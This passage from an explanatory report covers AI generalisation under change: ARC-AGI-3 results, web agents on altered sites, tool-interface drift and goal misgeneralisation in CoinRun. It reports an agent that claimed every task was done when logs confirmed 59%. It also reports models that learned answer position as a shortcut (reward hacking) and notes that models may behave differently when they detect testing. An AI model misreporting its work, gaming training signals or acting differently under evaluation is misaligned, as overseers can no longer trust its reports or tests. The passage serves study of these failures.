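Later experiments with small models support a more limited claim. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a model on problems that took at most four steps, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model could also solve problems that took up to 11 steps, but this result depends on suitable training data, including enough simple problems. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), writing out steps helped very small models with unfamiliar bracket puzzles, especially those that fell between the kinds in training. The models could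 not reliably extend the method to puzzles beyond that range.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, according to the revised version of the paper introducing it.

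By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It was tested on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. This harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

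Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this harness and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Much of its difficulty on the standard harness therefore seems to have come from trouble keeping track of what it had learned.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can't handle tasks unlike their training data, but they don't show how much the games differed from that data. The foundation keeps the scored games semi-private, but some other games have been public since March, so a developer could have trained a model on games similar to the scored ones.

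They are also weak evidence of how models handle change in ordinary use. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A player also knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar. By contrast, when PayPal replaced its chief executive, Luna could not tell from the question that its old answer was wrong. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests the ability to learn an unfamiliar environment, which is a different skill from noticing that a familiar one has changed.

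### Agents on altered websites

An agent is a program that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicking on a website or sending requests to other software. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial websites with 149 tasks, then altered the sites while keeping the tasks the same. The table shows the percentage of checkpoints that three of the eight models passed.

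| Change to the website | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 55.0 | 61.4 |
| Clutter in the page's code | 49.6 | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| Distorted layout | 49.1 | 41.6 | 54.8 |
| Actions sometimes fail | 45.5 | 47.7 | 54.0 |
| Pop-up windows | 39.8 | 42.3 | 50.3 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 29.0 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 23.4 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

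Changes in appearance reduced performance less than the change in what a click does. People passed every checkpoint in all seven settings, and the unannounced double click raised their average number of steps only from 7.0 to 7.7. GPT-5.2's average rose from 66 to 96, close to the limit of 100, so some of its failures probably came from running out of steps. All the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models may have smaller losses.

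Training on several versions of a site may help agents cope with design changes. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) recreated three web environments in six versions each, with designs from different eras of the internet. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single version. A new method that included several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7% and another's from 0.7% to 27.0%. The method also changed how the agents learned from examples, so the variety of versions may not account for all of the improvement.

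Agents that call other software directly face similar changes when its developers rename a field or add a function. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents as their available tools changed. Adding tools, merging them and rewriting their descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools made little difference. The agents could still use tools, but their established routines no longer worked, and they made many mistakes as they resorted to trial and error.

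A program called a validator can easily catch some of these failures by comparing each request with the tool's current specification. If a field has been renamed, for example, the validator can reject the request and return an error that explains why. In the main tests of *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), a validator could detect all but 2 of 67 failures caused by changed interfaces, and many of the failures could be repaired without retraining the model. A validator would not help with a field that keeps its name but changes its meaning, such as a price that switches from dollars to euros.

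The notes that agents store on past work can also become outdated when a tool changes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the tool's version with each note, but finds that developers rarely do so. According to *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026), nobody has yet tested how well agents adapt when their memory still reflects the old interface.

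An agent's own reports are a poor way to monitor its performance. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents actually did on six artificial websites. One agent reported that it had finished every task, but the logs confirmed only 59% of them. The benchmark also includes pairs of tasks that differ in a single control, such as a pop-up calendar instead of a typed date, but the published results do not yet give separate scores for the two versions.

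### Goal misgeneralisation

In these experiments, the agents mostly became less competent. An agent can also stay competent after a shift but pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

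In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

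The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The agent failed because it relied on direction, a spurious feature that had predicted the reward in every training level. To check what it had learned, the team made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so it was not aiming for the place where the coin used to be.

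The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from skill at avoiding obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new setting is low but, on average,

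p(its actions, if it pursues some goal) > p(its actions, if it follows a fixed routine)

In a simple grid, the calculated probability that a program was goal-directed was over 99.9% for one that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The distinction matters because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do far more harm than one that gets stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical outside such small environments.

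More varied training can correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them throughout the level. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

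*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may have little effect on ordinary training. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only 2% of training levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of the available reward. It can lose far more after deployment if the coin is elsewhere in every level. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. This gives the rare levels more influence. The method resembles training for the worst group, except that the developer does not have to define the groups.

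An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when only the proportions of familiar objects change. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless.

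Language models can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every example was accurate, but the models learned to favour an answer's position over its content, even on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Further training with the correct answers in varied positions reversed this preference, though unevenly.

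Developers can look for such failures by testing cases where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions, as in the test with randomly placed coins. But they have to think of the substitute first, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.
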